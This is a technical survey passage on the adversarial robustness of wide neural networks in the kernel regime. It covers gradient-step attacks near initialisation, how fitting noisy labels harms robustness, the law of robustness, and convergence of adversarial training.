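$$\delta=\eta\,\nabla_x f(x),\qquad |\eta|=\frac{C_2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2},$$

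with the appropriate sign, flips the prediction at $x$ for every network whose hidden weight vectors all lie within $C/\sqrt m$ of their initial values. The length of the step is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The width must satisfy

$$\max\big\{d^{2.4},\,C_3\log(1/\gamma)\big\}\le m\le C_4\exp(d^{0.24}),$$

where the constants do not depend on $m$ or $d$.

The theorem holds for every network whose weights stay within the allowed distance of their initial values, whatever the labels, loss or training algorithm, including adversarial training. It also covers networks obtained by multiplying all the hidden weights of such a network by the same positive number, because this rescaling doesn't change any prediction.

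The result extends from one input to a whole data distribution. On average over initialisations, the attack can fail on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most $10\gamma$. So with probability at least $1-10\gamma$, every network in the allowed region has a robust error of at least 0.9 for a budget of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any distribution of unit-length inputs, however easy the classes are to separate.

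### The three bounds in the proof

Suppose that $f(x)$ is positive, so the attacker steps against the gradient. Following the output along the step gives

$$f(x+\delta)\le f(x)-|\eta|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+|\eta|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\sup_{\delta'}\|\nabla f(x+\delta')-\nabla f(x)\| ,$$

where the supremum runs over all perturbations no longer than the step. To show that the right-hand side is negative, Wang and colleagues need to control the output, the gradient and the change in the gradient.

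The output is at most $2\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)}+C$, where the first term bounds the random initial output and the second bounds the change from moving every weight vector by up to $C/\sqrt m$. If the weight vectors moved by more than order $1/\sqrt m$, the output could grow with width, so the proof covers only movements up to that order.

The gradient's length is at least $\sqrt d/4$. It is about $\sqrt{d/2}$ at the initial weights, and moving the weights can reduce it in two ways. Shifting the weights of active neurons changes the gradient by at most $C$. At most order $\sqrt m$ neurons switch on or off, which changes the gradient by order $\sqrt d\,m^{-1/4}$. Both changes are small compared with $\sqrt d$ when $m$ and $d$ are large and $C$ is fixed.

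The third bound keeps the change in the gradient below a small fraction of $\sqrt d$ for every perturbation whose length is of order $1/\sqrt d$. Wang and colleagues place a fine grid over the possible perturbations, bound the change at each grid point and add up the probabilities that these bounds fail. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, and the spacing must shrink as the network widens. This puts powers of $\log(md)$ into the bound, and they stay small compared with a power of $d$ only if the width $m$ is at most $\exp(d^{0.24})$. The width must also be at least $d^{2.4}$ to keep the remaining sampling errors small.

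When all three bounds hold, a step size $|\eta|$ of order $1/d$ lowers the output by a constant amount, which can be made larger than $f(x)$.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

To test these predictions, Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish 0s from 1s on MNIST. They shrank the images to vary $d$ between 25 and 784 and used widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Training stopped as soon as any weight vector had moved further than $C/\sqrt m$, with $C$ between 10 and 40. Every network still had a test error below 1 per cent.

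For each test image, they searched for the smallest gradient step that flipped the prediction. The gradient grew roughly as $\sqrt d$, and the smallest successful perturbation shrank relative to the image, roughly as $1/\sqrt d$. Networks with a larger $C$ needed larger perturbations.

They then used PGD for adversarial training, moving the weights back into the allowed region after every update. With width 1,000 and $C=10$, robust accuracy dropped sharply when the budget reached about $5/\sqrt d$, and fell to zero at slightly larger budgets. For full-size images, $5/\sqrt d$ is about 0.18.

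A final experiment fixed $d=784$ and the budget at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy was zero for small distances but recovered completely once the limit exceeded about $25/\sqrt m$. At width 1,000 this distance is 0.79, less than 3 per cent of a weight vector's typical initial length of 28. Adversarial training could therefore find networks that resisted PGD attacks when it was allowed to move the weights a little further, but the task was very easy and stronger attacks might still succeed.

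These experiments support the predicted scaling, but they don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. At $d=784$, the lower limit on width, $d^{2.4}$, is about 8.8 million, far above the widths tested. In the upper limit, $\exp(784^{0.24})$ is only about 141, so the permitted range is empty unless the unspecified constant $C_4$ exceeds about 60,000. With $C_4=1$, no width is permitted until $d$ reaches about three million. The theorem therefore describes a trend in very high dimensions and does not prove that a particular MNIST network is vulnerable.

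### What "near" means in high dimensions

Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. Their experiment supports this if "lazy" means that $C$ stays fixed. But the kernel regime only requires that $C$ not grow with width, so $C$ may still depend on the data and the dimension.

The proof works only when $C$ is small compared with $\sqrt d$, because the second bound subtracts $C$ from an initial gradient of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. For full-size MNIST images $\sqrt{d/2}$ is 19.8, so the bound gives no information at $C = 25$, a value at which the experiment produced robust networks. Whether such a network is still in the kernel regime depends on its width. Moving every weight vector by $25/\sqrt m$ could switch on or off up to 57 per cent of the neurons for a given input at width 1,000, but only about 6 per cent at width 100,000.

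Ordinary kernel training can also require a large $C$. In the two-point example, where the coefficients of the two kernel functions tend to $\pm3$, each neuron moves by at most $3/\sqrt m$. When the training inputs are 0.01 radians apart and have opposite labels, the coefficients are about $\pm619$, and a neuron active on just one of the inputs moves by about $619/\sqrt m$. A sufficiently wide network fits both datasets with a nearly constant kernel, but the theorem would apply to the second dataset only if the dimension were well above $619^2 \approx 380{,}000$.

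The upper limit on width also excludes infinite width at a fixed dimension, where kernel regression is exact. Montanari and Wu removed this limit for untrained networks, so the limit may only reflect the method of proof, but the theorem for trained networks still has it.

### Removing the random start

The large gradient in the second bound comes from the random initial function. Mirrored initialisation removes it by making both the output and the input gradient exactly zero at the start. The theorem assumes independent output signs, so it does not apply to such a network.

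The two-point example shows how much the random start can matter. Suppose the two training inputs have 784 dimensions instead of 2. The kernel depends only on angles, so the kernel prediction at the test input 20 degrees from $x_1$ is still 0.36 and still flips after a rotation of 10 degrees. With an ordinary random start, training leaves a random function that changes the output at this input by only about 0.12. But that function has a gradient of length about 20, almost all of it in directions where no training data correct it. A rotation of about $0.36/20=0.018$ radians, or 1 degree, is typically enough to flip the prediction.

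Multiplying the initial output by 0.1 has an intermediate effect. It reduces the random gradient to about 2, similar in size to the slope of the kernel prediction, and raises the required rotation to about 7 degrees. The kernel prediction is the same in all three cases.

Starting with zero output does not make a network robust, because the kernel prediction can be fragile too. The networks that Tsilivis and Kempe attacked started with very small outputs, and their robust accuracy still fell to zero. Montanari and Wu also cite Gal Vardi and colleagues, who proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow to classify every example correctly are non-robust when the number of examples is at most about $\sqrt d$.

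Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, tried to calculate the effect of random initialisation exactly. They assume unlimited noiseless training data, Gaussian inputs, a quadratic target function $x^\top Bx$ (minus its mean) and, for the tangent-kernel results, quadratic activations. They also assume that width and input dimension grow in proportion. They measure sensitivity as the network's average squared input gradient divided by the target's. According to their theorem, including the initial output leaves the linearised network's average test error unchanged but adds the untrained network's sensitivity to that of the trained one.

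These two statements cannot both hold for a fully trained network with $m\ge d$. The test error of such a network tends to zero, so the trained function approaches the target. Both functions are quadratic, and for Gaussian inputs the average squared difference between their gradients is at most twice the average squared difference between their values. The trained network's sensitivity must therefore approach the target's, with nothing added. Dohmatob and Bietti report simulations that match their formulas, but the contradiction remains.

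A result in their appendix fits the rest of the theory better. When only the output layer is trained, with a ridge penalty as a proxy for early stopping, random initialization increases both test error and sensitivity. This effect disappears as the penalty goes to zero if data are unlimited, because training can then remove the initial function completely. With finite data, some of that function remains even without a penalty, as in the two-point example.

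Without the initial output, their results do not favour feature learning over lazy training. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity and $m=d/2$, both kinds of network leave half of the target's variance unexplained and have half of its sensitivity. If the target depends on a single direction, the lazy network leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained and has 37.5 per cent of the target's sensitivity, while the fully trained network fits the target perfectly and so matches its sensitivity. Low sensitivity here partly reflects a poor fit, and because it is an average gradient, it does not directly measure how often an attack succeeds.

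### Width, depth and the scale of the initial weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, concluded more optimistically that width eventually improves robustness. They measure how much a random perturbation changes the output, to first order and averaged over inputs and initialisations. An attacker instead looks for the worst perturbation. In $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation changes a linear function by only about $1/\sqrt d$ as much as the worst perturbation of the same length, or about 1/28 as much for MNIST. A wide network can therefore be stable under random noise and still have the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe.

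For lazy ReLU networks with $L$ weight layers and one output, their bound on the change per unit of perturbation is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sqrt{L^3m}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$$

under one standard initialisation. As the width increases, the first term rises until $m=L^3/2$ and then vanishes, so the bound tends to a constant. For ten layers, the peak is at a width of 500. Earlier bounds had grown without limit as $\sqrt m$. In experiments on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384, the measured sensitivity also rose and then fell.

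The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. With He initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, the bound worsens polynomially with depth. With LeCun initialisation, which halves that variance, the bound improves by a factor of $\sqrt2$ with each extra layer. The experiments showed both trends.

Much of this contrast comes from scale. LeCun initialization divides each He weight by $\sqrt2$, which only multiplies the output of a ReLU network without biases by a positive constant. Before training, the two networks therefore have the same decision boundary and are equally easy to attack, even though the LeCun network has a much smaller gradient. The smaller scale can still help after training, because it makes the network's random initial output small compared with the labels it has to fit.

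Zhu and colleagues also studied two-layer networks with initial weights so small that training leaves the lazy regime. For these networks, their bound improves steadily with width, and the measured sensitivity was well below that of lazy networks. The theorem covers only early training, when the output may still be close to zero. Since their measure does not compare the change in output with the margin, a low value at that stage is weak evidence that the network resists attacks.

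### Do robust networks exist near initialisation?

The theorem by Wang and colleagues appears to contradict a 2019 analysis by Ruiqi Gao, Tianle Cai and colleagues, who proved that adversarial training of wide networks converges to nearly the lowest robust training loss available near the initial weights. That loss can be small only if a robust network exists near those weights, which Gao and colleagues assumed. Wang and colleagues reply that their theorem rules out such networks, so the assumption may be false. They add that the convergence result concerns the training data, while their theorem also applies to test inputs.

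The two analyses differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues mention that one uses smooth activations and the other ReLU, and that one ties the output weights together while the other draws them independently, but they think these differences may not matter. Smoothness probably doesn't, since Bubeck and colleagues found the same weakness in random networks with smooth activations. The output weights could matter much more, because if the tied weights come in opposite pairs that cancel, as in mirrored initialisation, the network does not start with a large gradient and the second bound no longer holds.

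The allowed distance may matter even with independent output weights. By the first two bounds, to resist a fixed budget as the dimension $d$ grows, a network needs $C$ to grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$, either to build a large enough margin or to cancel the initial gradient. The theorem excludes this growth by holding $C$ fixed. The kernel regime allows it, because when $C$ is of order $\sqrt d$, the share of neurons that can switch is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is small if the network is much wider than the input dimension.

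## How fitting noisy labels destroys robustness

A network that starts with zero output avoids the fragility of a random initial function, but it can still become fragile during training by fitting errors in its labels. Statisticians study this problem in regression, where each label is the value of an unknown target function plus noise, $Y=f^*(X)+\xi$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The standard risk of an estimate $\hat f$ is the average of $(\hat f(X)-f^*(X))^2$ over new inputs. The adversarial risk lets an attacker move the input first:

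$$R_A(\hat f,f^*)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big(\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

The expectation is over the training data and the test input $X$, and $r$ is the maximum Euclidean distance the attacker can move the input. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, use this definition for inputs in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. The definition compares the estimate at the moved input with the target at the original input, so even a perfect estimate has some adversarial risk wherever the target varies.

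### Small average error, large error nearby

Suppose the target is zero everywhere, and the estimate is zero except at the training inputs, where it equals the noisy label. A new input almost never coincides with a training input, so the standard risk is zero. But an attacker can move the new input to whichever training input within reach has the largest noise.

In one dimension, with Gaussian noise, evenly spread inputs and $r=0.01$, an adversary can reach about 2 of 100 training inputs, and the larger of their two squared noise values averages $1.6\sigma^2$. With 1,000 training inputs, about 20 are within reach and the largest squared value averages $4.9\sigma^2$. With 10,000, about 200 are within reach and the average is $9.0\sigma^2$. In $d$ dimensions, the number within reach is of order $nr^d$. The largest of $N$ squared Gaussian values grows in proportion to $\log N$, so the adversarial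 risk grows as $\log(nr^d)$. A continuous estimate behaves the same way if it has a narrow spike at each noisy training input.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, turn this into a bound for every method that fits its training labels to within some tolerance $\delta$. The fit adds a cost of order

$$\int \mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

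to the best achievable adversarial risk. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero, so noise smaller than $\delta$ costs nothing. If $\delta$ exceeds a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, about the size of the largest of $n$ Gaussian noise values, the extra cost is negligible. If $\delta$ stays below a constant, the cost is of order $nr^d$ when $nr^d$ is small, which is roughly the chance that a training input lies within reach. Once $nr^d$ is of order 1, the risk no longer tends to zero, and beyond that it grows as $\log(nr^d)$.

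Peng and Yang call the harm from additional data the curse of sample size, and they demonstrate it in simulations. They compared ordinary local polynomial regression with a version that fits every label exactly and still achieves the best possible convergence rate when there is no attack. In one test with $r=0.1$, increasing the sample size from 80 to 300 lowered the ordinary method's adversarial risk from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised the interpolating version's from 1.23 to 2.25.

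They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the error on unperturbed inputs rose by 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial error, for an attack of size 0.1 per coordinate, more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. It grew less sharply with all seven predictors, as the theory predicts, because training inputs are further apart in higher dimensions.

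This effect of dimension limits what the argument can explain. With 1,000 uniformly spread inputs, a ball must have a radius of 0.0005 in one dimension, but about 0.46 in ten, to contain one input on average. An attacker's imperceptible change to a photograph will not normally reach another training photograph.

### The best possible risk

To judge a trained network, we need to know how well any method could do. The answer depends on the smoothness of the target, which Hou and colleagues measure with a Sobolev norm:

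$$\|f\|_{H^s}^2=\int(1+|\omega|^2)^s\,|F(\omega)|^2\,d\omega .$$

Here $F(\omega)$ is the strength of the frequency $\omega$ in $f$, so a larger $s$ penalises rapid variation more heavily. For a whole number $s$, the norm is finite when all derivatives up to order $s$ have finite average squares.

This norm is relevant because the RKHS of the ReLU NTK on the unit cube is the Sobolev space with $s=(d+1)/2$, and the RKHS and Sobolev norms agree up to constant factors. In one dimension $s=1$, so the NTK's norm controls the function and its first derivative, as does the norm of the exponential kernel in the background section. The result holds for fully connected networks with biases and at least two hidden layers.

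For targets with a bounded Sobolev norm of order $s$, Hou and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case adversarial risk any method can guarantee is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The first term is the error due to the attack. A target with $s\ge1$ typically changes by order $r$ over a distance $r$, which gives a squared error of order $r^2$, and rougher targets change more. The second term is the usual error from learning from $n$ noisy examples. The proof assumes that the inputs cover the whole cube with a density bounded above and below, that the noise has Gaussian-like tails, and that $d$ is fixed.

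A wide network achieves this rate if training stops at time

$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)} .$$

Hou and colleagues divide the squared loss by $n$, so their time $t$ corresponds to $t/n$ in the earlier formulas. Stopping at $t^*$ filters out enough of the noise to keep the RKHS norm of the network's function bounded on average, so its output cannot vary much within the attack radius. With $n=1{,}000$, $d=5$ and $s=3$, $t^*$ is about 43 and the learning term is about 0.023. Ignoring constants, the attack term exceeds the learning term once the radius passes about 0.15.

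The theorem requires $s>d/2$ and a mirrored initialisation. It applies to real networks through a bound of order $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$ on the gap between the network and kernel regression, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Like the bound by Plenk and colleagues, this one covers inputs that an attacker chooses after training. But halving it requires $m$ to be more than 4,000 times larger.

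### Training for too long

If training continues indefinitely, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant. Hou and colleagues prove that its adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$ if the noise is Gaussian, the target is bounded and $nr^d$ tends to infinity. The interpolant fits every training label inside the attacker's ball, so its values there vary by at least the range of the noise minus the variation of the target.

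The same lower bound holds at every time $t>n^{6/d+1}$, so the harm can occur before training reaches exact interpolation. The exponent comes from the closest pair of training inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is proportional to their distance, which is typically about $n^{-2/d}$. Fitting the difference between their labels therefore takes time of order $n^{1+2/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound uses $6/d$ instead of $2/d$ to allow for unusually close pairs.

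The lower bound applies only long after the best stopping time. In the example with $d=5$ and 1,000 training inputs, the best stopping time is 43, but the bound applies only after time four million or so. In one dimension, it applies only after time $10^{21}$.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) cover part of this interval with a result that involves no attacker. In *Mind the spikes*, they study kernels on the sphere, including those of deep ReLU networks. They prove that from times of order $n^{1+1/d}$ onwards (about 4,000 in the same example), the expected standard risk of such a network's kernel stays above a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$, however large $n$ becomes. The adversarial risk is at least as large as the standard risk, so it cannot tend to zero either.

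Hou and colleagues tested the theory by evaluating the kernel formula directly, with budgets of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. They used a noisy sine curve in one dimension, a five-dimensional version of it, and a medical dataset that uses ten measurements per patient to predict the progression of diabetes. In all three cases the adversarial risk fell and then rose during training. The increase was large in one dimension, while in the other two cases the risk levelled off at a high value.

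They read all three curves as confirming the logarithmic lower bound, but only the one-dimensional case gives it much support. With 400 training inputs in five dimensions and a budget of 0.05, the expected number of training inputs within the attacker's reach is below 0.001. The attacker therefore almost never reaches a spike's peak, so the rise must come from ordinary overfitting and steeper slopes between training inputs.

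They also trained a real network, with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, on ten one-dimensional examples. Its adversarial loss was U-shaped too. At the best stopping time, the learned function followed the target smoothly. By the end of training, it had sharp peaks at the noisy training inputs.

As a possible remedy, they tried smoothing the predictions of the fully trained kernel model. For each test input, they evaluated the model at many randomly perturbed copies and discarded the most extreme outputs. This kept the risk stable on the one-dimensional data even after a million units of training time, but it performed poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data. Discarding extremes removes a narrow spike because it affects few of the copies, but it doesn't correct overfitting that has distorted the function over a wider region, because most of the copies then share the error.

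### Spikes that are harmless on average

The NTK's interpolant performs badly even without an attacker because its spikes are too wide. A spike of height 1 and width $q$ has a squared kernel norm of order $1/q$, so narrower spikes have larger norms. The minimum-norm solution therefore spreads the error from each noisy label over much of the gap between neighbouring training inputs, and together these regions cover a fixed share of the input space.

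Haas and colleagues changed the kernel so that narrow spikes have a small norm. To a smooth kernel $K$ they add a second kernel of height $\rho$ that is almost zero beyond a very short distance. Different training inputs are too far apart for the second kernel to connect them, so the Gram matrix becomes approximately $K(X,X)+\rho I$. At a typical new input the second kernel contributes almost nothing, so the prediction is approximately that of kernel ridge regression with kernel $K$ and ridge $\rho$, but at a training input the prediction still equals the label. In the two-point example with opposite labels, a spike kernel of height $1/3$ gives an output of about 0.5 right beside $x_1$ and exactly 1 at $x_1$.

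In any fixed dimension, the standard risk of this interpolant tends to zero as $n$ grows, provided the heights and widths are suitable. Wide networks can reproduce the construction if their activation includes a small, fast oscillation. Haas and colleagues added a sine wave of amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100 to the ReLU and trained a network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. This network fitted every point and had nearly the lowest possible test error, whereas the ordinary ReLU network overfitted badly.

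The advantage disappears under attack. Hou and colleagues proved the same lower bound, of order $\log(nr^d)$ after time $n^{6/d+1}$, for a kernel of this type built from the NTK and spikes of width $n^{-3/d}$. The spikes are harmless to random test inputs because they are narrow, but an attacker can move an input to a spike's peak.

### Noise in high-dimensional data

In high dimensions, an attacker can exploit fitted noise without reaching a training input. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression with a few high-variance features and a long tail of low-variance ones. In this setting, a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict new data well, which is called benign overfitting. This is possible because the tail features of different training examples are nearly orthogonal, so they add approximately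 $\tau I$ to the Gram matrix, where $\tau$ is their total variance. The tail therefore acts as a ridge penalty on the high-variance features and absorbs the noise, much as the spike kernel does.

The tail coefficients must have a squared length of about $n\sigma^2/\tau$ to fit the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 100,000 tail features of equal variance, with $\tau=10$. The squared length is then $100\sigma^2$, but a new input has a variance of only 0.0001 along each tail feature, so the fitted noise adds $0.01\sigma^2$ to the standard risk. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the input along the coefficient vector and add at least $\sigma^2$, a hundred times as much. This budget is only about 3 per cent of the length of the input's tail part.

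Hao and Zhang prove that in this setting, if the noise is not too small, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolant tends to zero while its adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed budget. They extend the result to the linearisation of a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained. The input dimension must grow faster than the number of examples, and the width must grow faster than the square of the dimension. They also assume that the linearised network can represent the target after a parameter change of bounded length.

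A ridge helps, but it can increase the standard risk. Under further conditions, Hao and Zhang prove that for every choice of ridge, either the adversarial risk diverges or the standard risk becomes arbitrarily many times larger than without a ridge. This is weaker than their conclusion that the two risks cannot both be small, because the standard risk could still tend to zero, but more slowly than without a ridge.

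Without noise, the linear interpolant is a projection of the true coefficient vector, so its norm is no larger than that vector's, and Hao and Zhang therefore consider it robust. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a ridge penalty can still improve robustness. They assume Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, let $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion, and allow only perturbations that leave the true output unchanged. The attacker can then exploit only the part of the estimate orthogonal to the true coefficients. The ridge penalty shrinks this part faster than it increases the error along the true direction.

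Their formula gives the interpolant a standard risk of 0.50 and a robust risk of 0.766 when $d=2n$, the true coefficients have length 1 and the budget is 0.4. A ridge of 0.2 raises the standard risk to 0.517 but lowers the robust risk to 0.746. For $d=8n$ the interpolant's robust risk is 1.09, which is worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero. These differences are bounded, whereas Hao and Zhang's noisy interpolant has unbounded risk. Donhauser and colleagues find a similar benefit from regularisation in adversarially trained linear classifiers, a simple case of robust overfitting.

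### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Another explanation for fragile interpolation is that the model is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If a model with $p$ parameters brings the average squared training error to $\Delta$ below the noise variance $\sigma^2$, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

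$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels generally takes about $n$ parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere. Isoperimetry implies that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average except with probability about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Any such function therefore matches $n$ random labels of $\pm1$ with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of moderate size can represent only about $e^p$ distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

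The bound is essentially the best possible, since a sum of smooth bumps around well-separated inputs fits any labels with $n(d+1)$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke assume weights of at most polynomial size, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies two-layer networks without that restriction. Bubeck and Sellke also tried to apply the law to MNIST. They guessed that its images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, and from this estimated that a robust network needs between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at three million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

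An infinitely wide network has more than enough parameters to satisfy the law, but its interpolant can still be fragile, because the law gives only a necessary condition for robustness. Gradient descent in the kernel regime finds the interpolant with the smallest RKHS norm, which need not have a small Lipschitz constant. In a fixed dimension, extra parameters eventually stop helping, because as $n$ grows, some training inputs with different noise come arbitrarily close together, and no function with a fixed Lipschitz constant can fit them all.

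Whether a sufficiently large model becomes robust also depends on its kernel. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) proves that random-feature models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. Models based on the NTK of a two-layer network can become robust once they have about $nd$ parameters, but the proof requires an even activation ($\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$). ReLU is not even, so this result does not cover the networks that Hou and colleagues analyse.

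Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, because their lower bound applies only to models with training error below that level. This agrees with the early-stopping theorem of Hou and colleagues.

### Early stopping and fragility near initialisation

The early-stopping theorem seems to conflict with the result of Wang and colleagues that a single small gradient step fools every network close enough to its random initial weights. A network whose training stops early in the kernel regime has moved very little from those weights, yet Hou and colleagues prove that it is as robust as any method can be, up to a constant factor.

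Much of the conflict disappears once we account for the dimension. Wang and colleagues let $d$ grow and use perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$. Hou and colleagues fix $d$, so $1/\sqrt d$ is a constant, and their guarantee becomes strong only as $r$ shrinks below it. The random initial function of the two-layer network has a gradient of length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, so a step of length $r$ along the gradient changes the output by about $r\sqrt{d/2}$ and adds about $r^2d/2$ to the squared error. For fixed $d$ this is of order $r^2$, the same order as the error that an attack unavoidably adds. But for $d=784$ and $r=0.036$ it is about 0.5, as large as the average squared output. The initial function can therefore be very easy to attack in high dimension even though it is compatible with the optimal rate for fixed $d$.

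Another difference is that Hou and colleagues use mirrored initialisation, which removes the random initial function that the proof by Wang and colleagues relies on. Early stopping alone would leave most of that function in place.

Hou and colleagues bound a squared error, while Wang and colleagues count sign flips. If the target is at least $\mu$ away from zero at an input, flipping the sign of the prediction requires a squared error of at least $\mu^2$. The share of such inputs on which an attacker can flip the sign is therefore at most $R_A/\mu^2$, where $R_A$ is the adversarial risk. If the risk is 0.01, this bound is 4 per cent for $\mu=0.5$ but 100 per cent for $\mu=0.1$. A large squared error also need not flip any sign, since a noisy spike can push a positive prediction further up.

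The guarantee of Hou and colleagues is of little use for image classifiers. Its constants may depend on $d$ in any way, and the condition $s>d/2$ requires a target on 784-pixel images to have more than 392 derivatives in the Sobolev sense. They leave open the case where the dimension grows with the number of examples. It is also unknown whether, in that case, early stopping from a mirrored start protects a network against perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$.

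## Adversarial training in the kernel regime

Early stopping limits how closely a network fits its labels, but the network still trains only on clean inputs. Adversarial training attacks every training input afresh at each step, and this breaks the formula for the trained network even when the kernel stays constant. Write $x_j'(t)$ for the attacked version of $x_j$ at time $t$. Under squared loss the output then changes at the rate

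$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\big(x,x_j'(t)\big)\,\big(f_t(x_j'(t))-y_j\big).$$

In ordinary training, setting $x$ to each training input in turn gives $n$ linear equations for $n$ unknown outputs. In adversarial training, the right-hand side contains outputs at attacked inputs, which change during training in a way that depends on $f_t$. The equation is therefore nonlinear, and the matrix exponential no longer solves it. The trained function is also no longer a weighted sum of $n$ kernel functions, because every attacked input used during training adds its own kernel function.

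Theorists have responded in two ways. Some bound the robust loss without solving the equation, and others simplify the attack until a solution exists.

### Convergence without a formula

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treat training as a repeated game. At step $t$ the attacker picks the attacked inputs, which fixes a loss $L_t$, and the learner takes one gradient step on it. Near its initial weights a wide network is almost linear in those weights, so each $L_t$ is almost convex. For convex losses, gradient descent with step size $h$ satisfies

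$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(w_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(w^*)+\frac{\|w_1-w^*\|^2}{2hT}+\frac{hG^2}{2}$$

for any fixed weights $w^*$, where $G$ bounds the length of the gradients. The last two terms shrink as $1/\sqrt T$ if $h$ does. An attack aimed at $w_t$ cannot hurt $w^*$ more than the worst attack on $w^*$, so the first term on the right is at most the worst-case robust loss of $w^*$. If some network near the start is robust on the training data, adversarial training therefore finds one that resists the attack used in training.

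The theorem for deep ReLU networks assumes that the loss is convex and smooth in the output, as cross-entropy is, and that training moves the weights back into a ball of radius $R$ (in suitable units) around their initial values after every step. To come within $\tau$ of the lowest worst-case robust loss in that ball, a network with $H$ trained layers needs a width of order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$, and at least of order $d^2$. With three layers, $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the first expression is about $4\times10^{14}$.

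For a two-layer network with a smooth activation, a width of order $R^4/\tau^2$ is enough, and the projection is unnecessary. The theorem by Wang and colleagues about fragile networks near initialisation does not apply to this network, because its neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel.

To ensure that the ball contains a robust network, Gao and colleagues assume that the RKHS contains a function close to the right label throughout the neighbourhood of every training input. For many kernels, such a function exists if neighbourhoods with different labels do not overlap, but its norm, which determines $R$, can grow exponentially with the dimension $d$. For a squared ReLU activation, the required width is $(1/\tau)^{\Omega(d)}$, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to $d$.

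In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed this exponential dependence for two-layer ReLU networks. They train only the hidden weights, on unit-norm inputs, and need no projection. They assume that training inputs are at least $\Delta$ apart, where $\Delta$ is larger than twice the budget $\varepsilon$. The required width is then polynomial in $d$ and in $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma=\Delta(\Delta-2\varepsilon)$.

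The quantity $\gamma$ comes from an explicit robust function,

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,q(x_i^\top x),$$

in which the polynomial $q$ is close to 1 near $x_i^\top x=1$ and close to 0 further away. For unit vectors, $x_i^\top x=1-\tfrac12\|x-x_i\|^2$. An attacked version of $x_i$ therefore has an inner product with $x_i$ of at least $1-\varepsilon^2/2$, and an attacked version of any other training input has at most $1-(\Delta-\varepsilon)^2/2$. The gap between these values is exactly $\gamma/2$. A narrower gap needs a polynomial of higher degree, and the cost of representing it near the initial weights grows exponentially with the degree.

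The bound is sensitive to near-duplicates. With 1,000 examples, $\tau=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ is about 800 if the inputs are about 1.22 apart, as random ones are in this setting, but $10^{200}$ if the closest pair is 0.2 apart. Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 CIFAR-10 training images, measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the whole training set, and found that very few had a close neighbour. One could discard those few images from training and accept errors on them.

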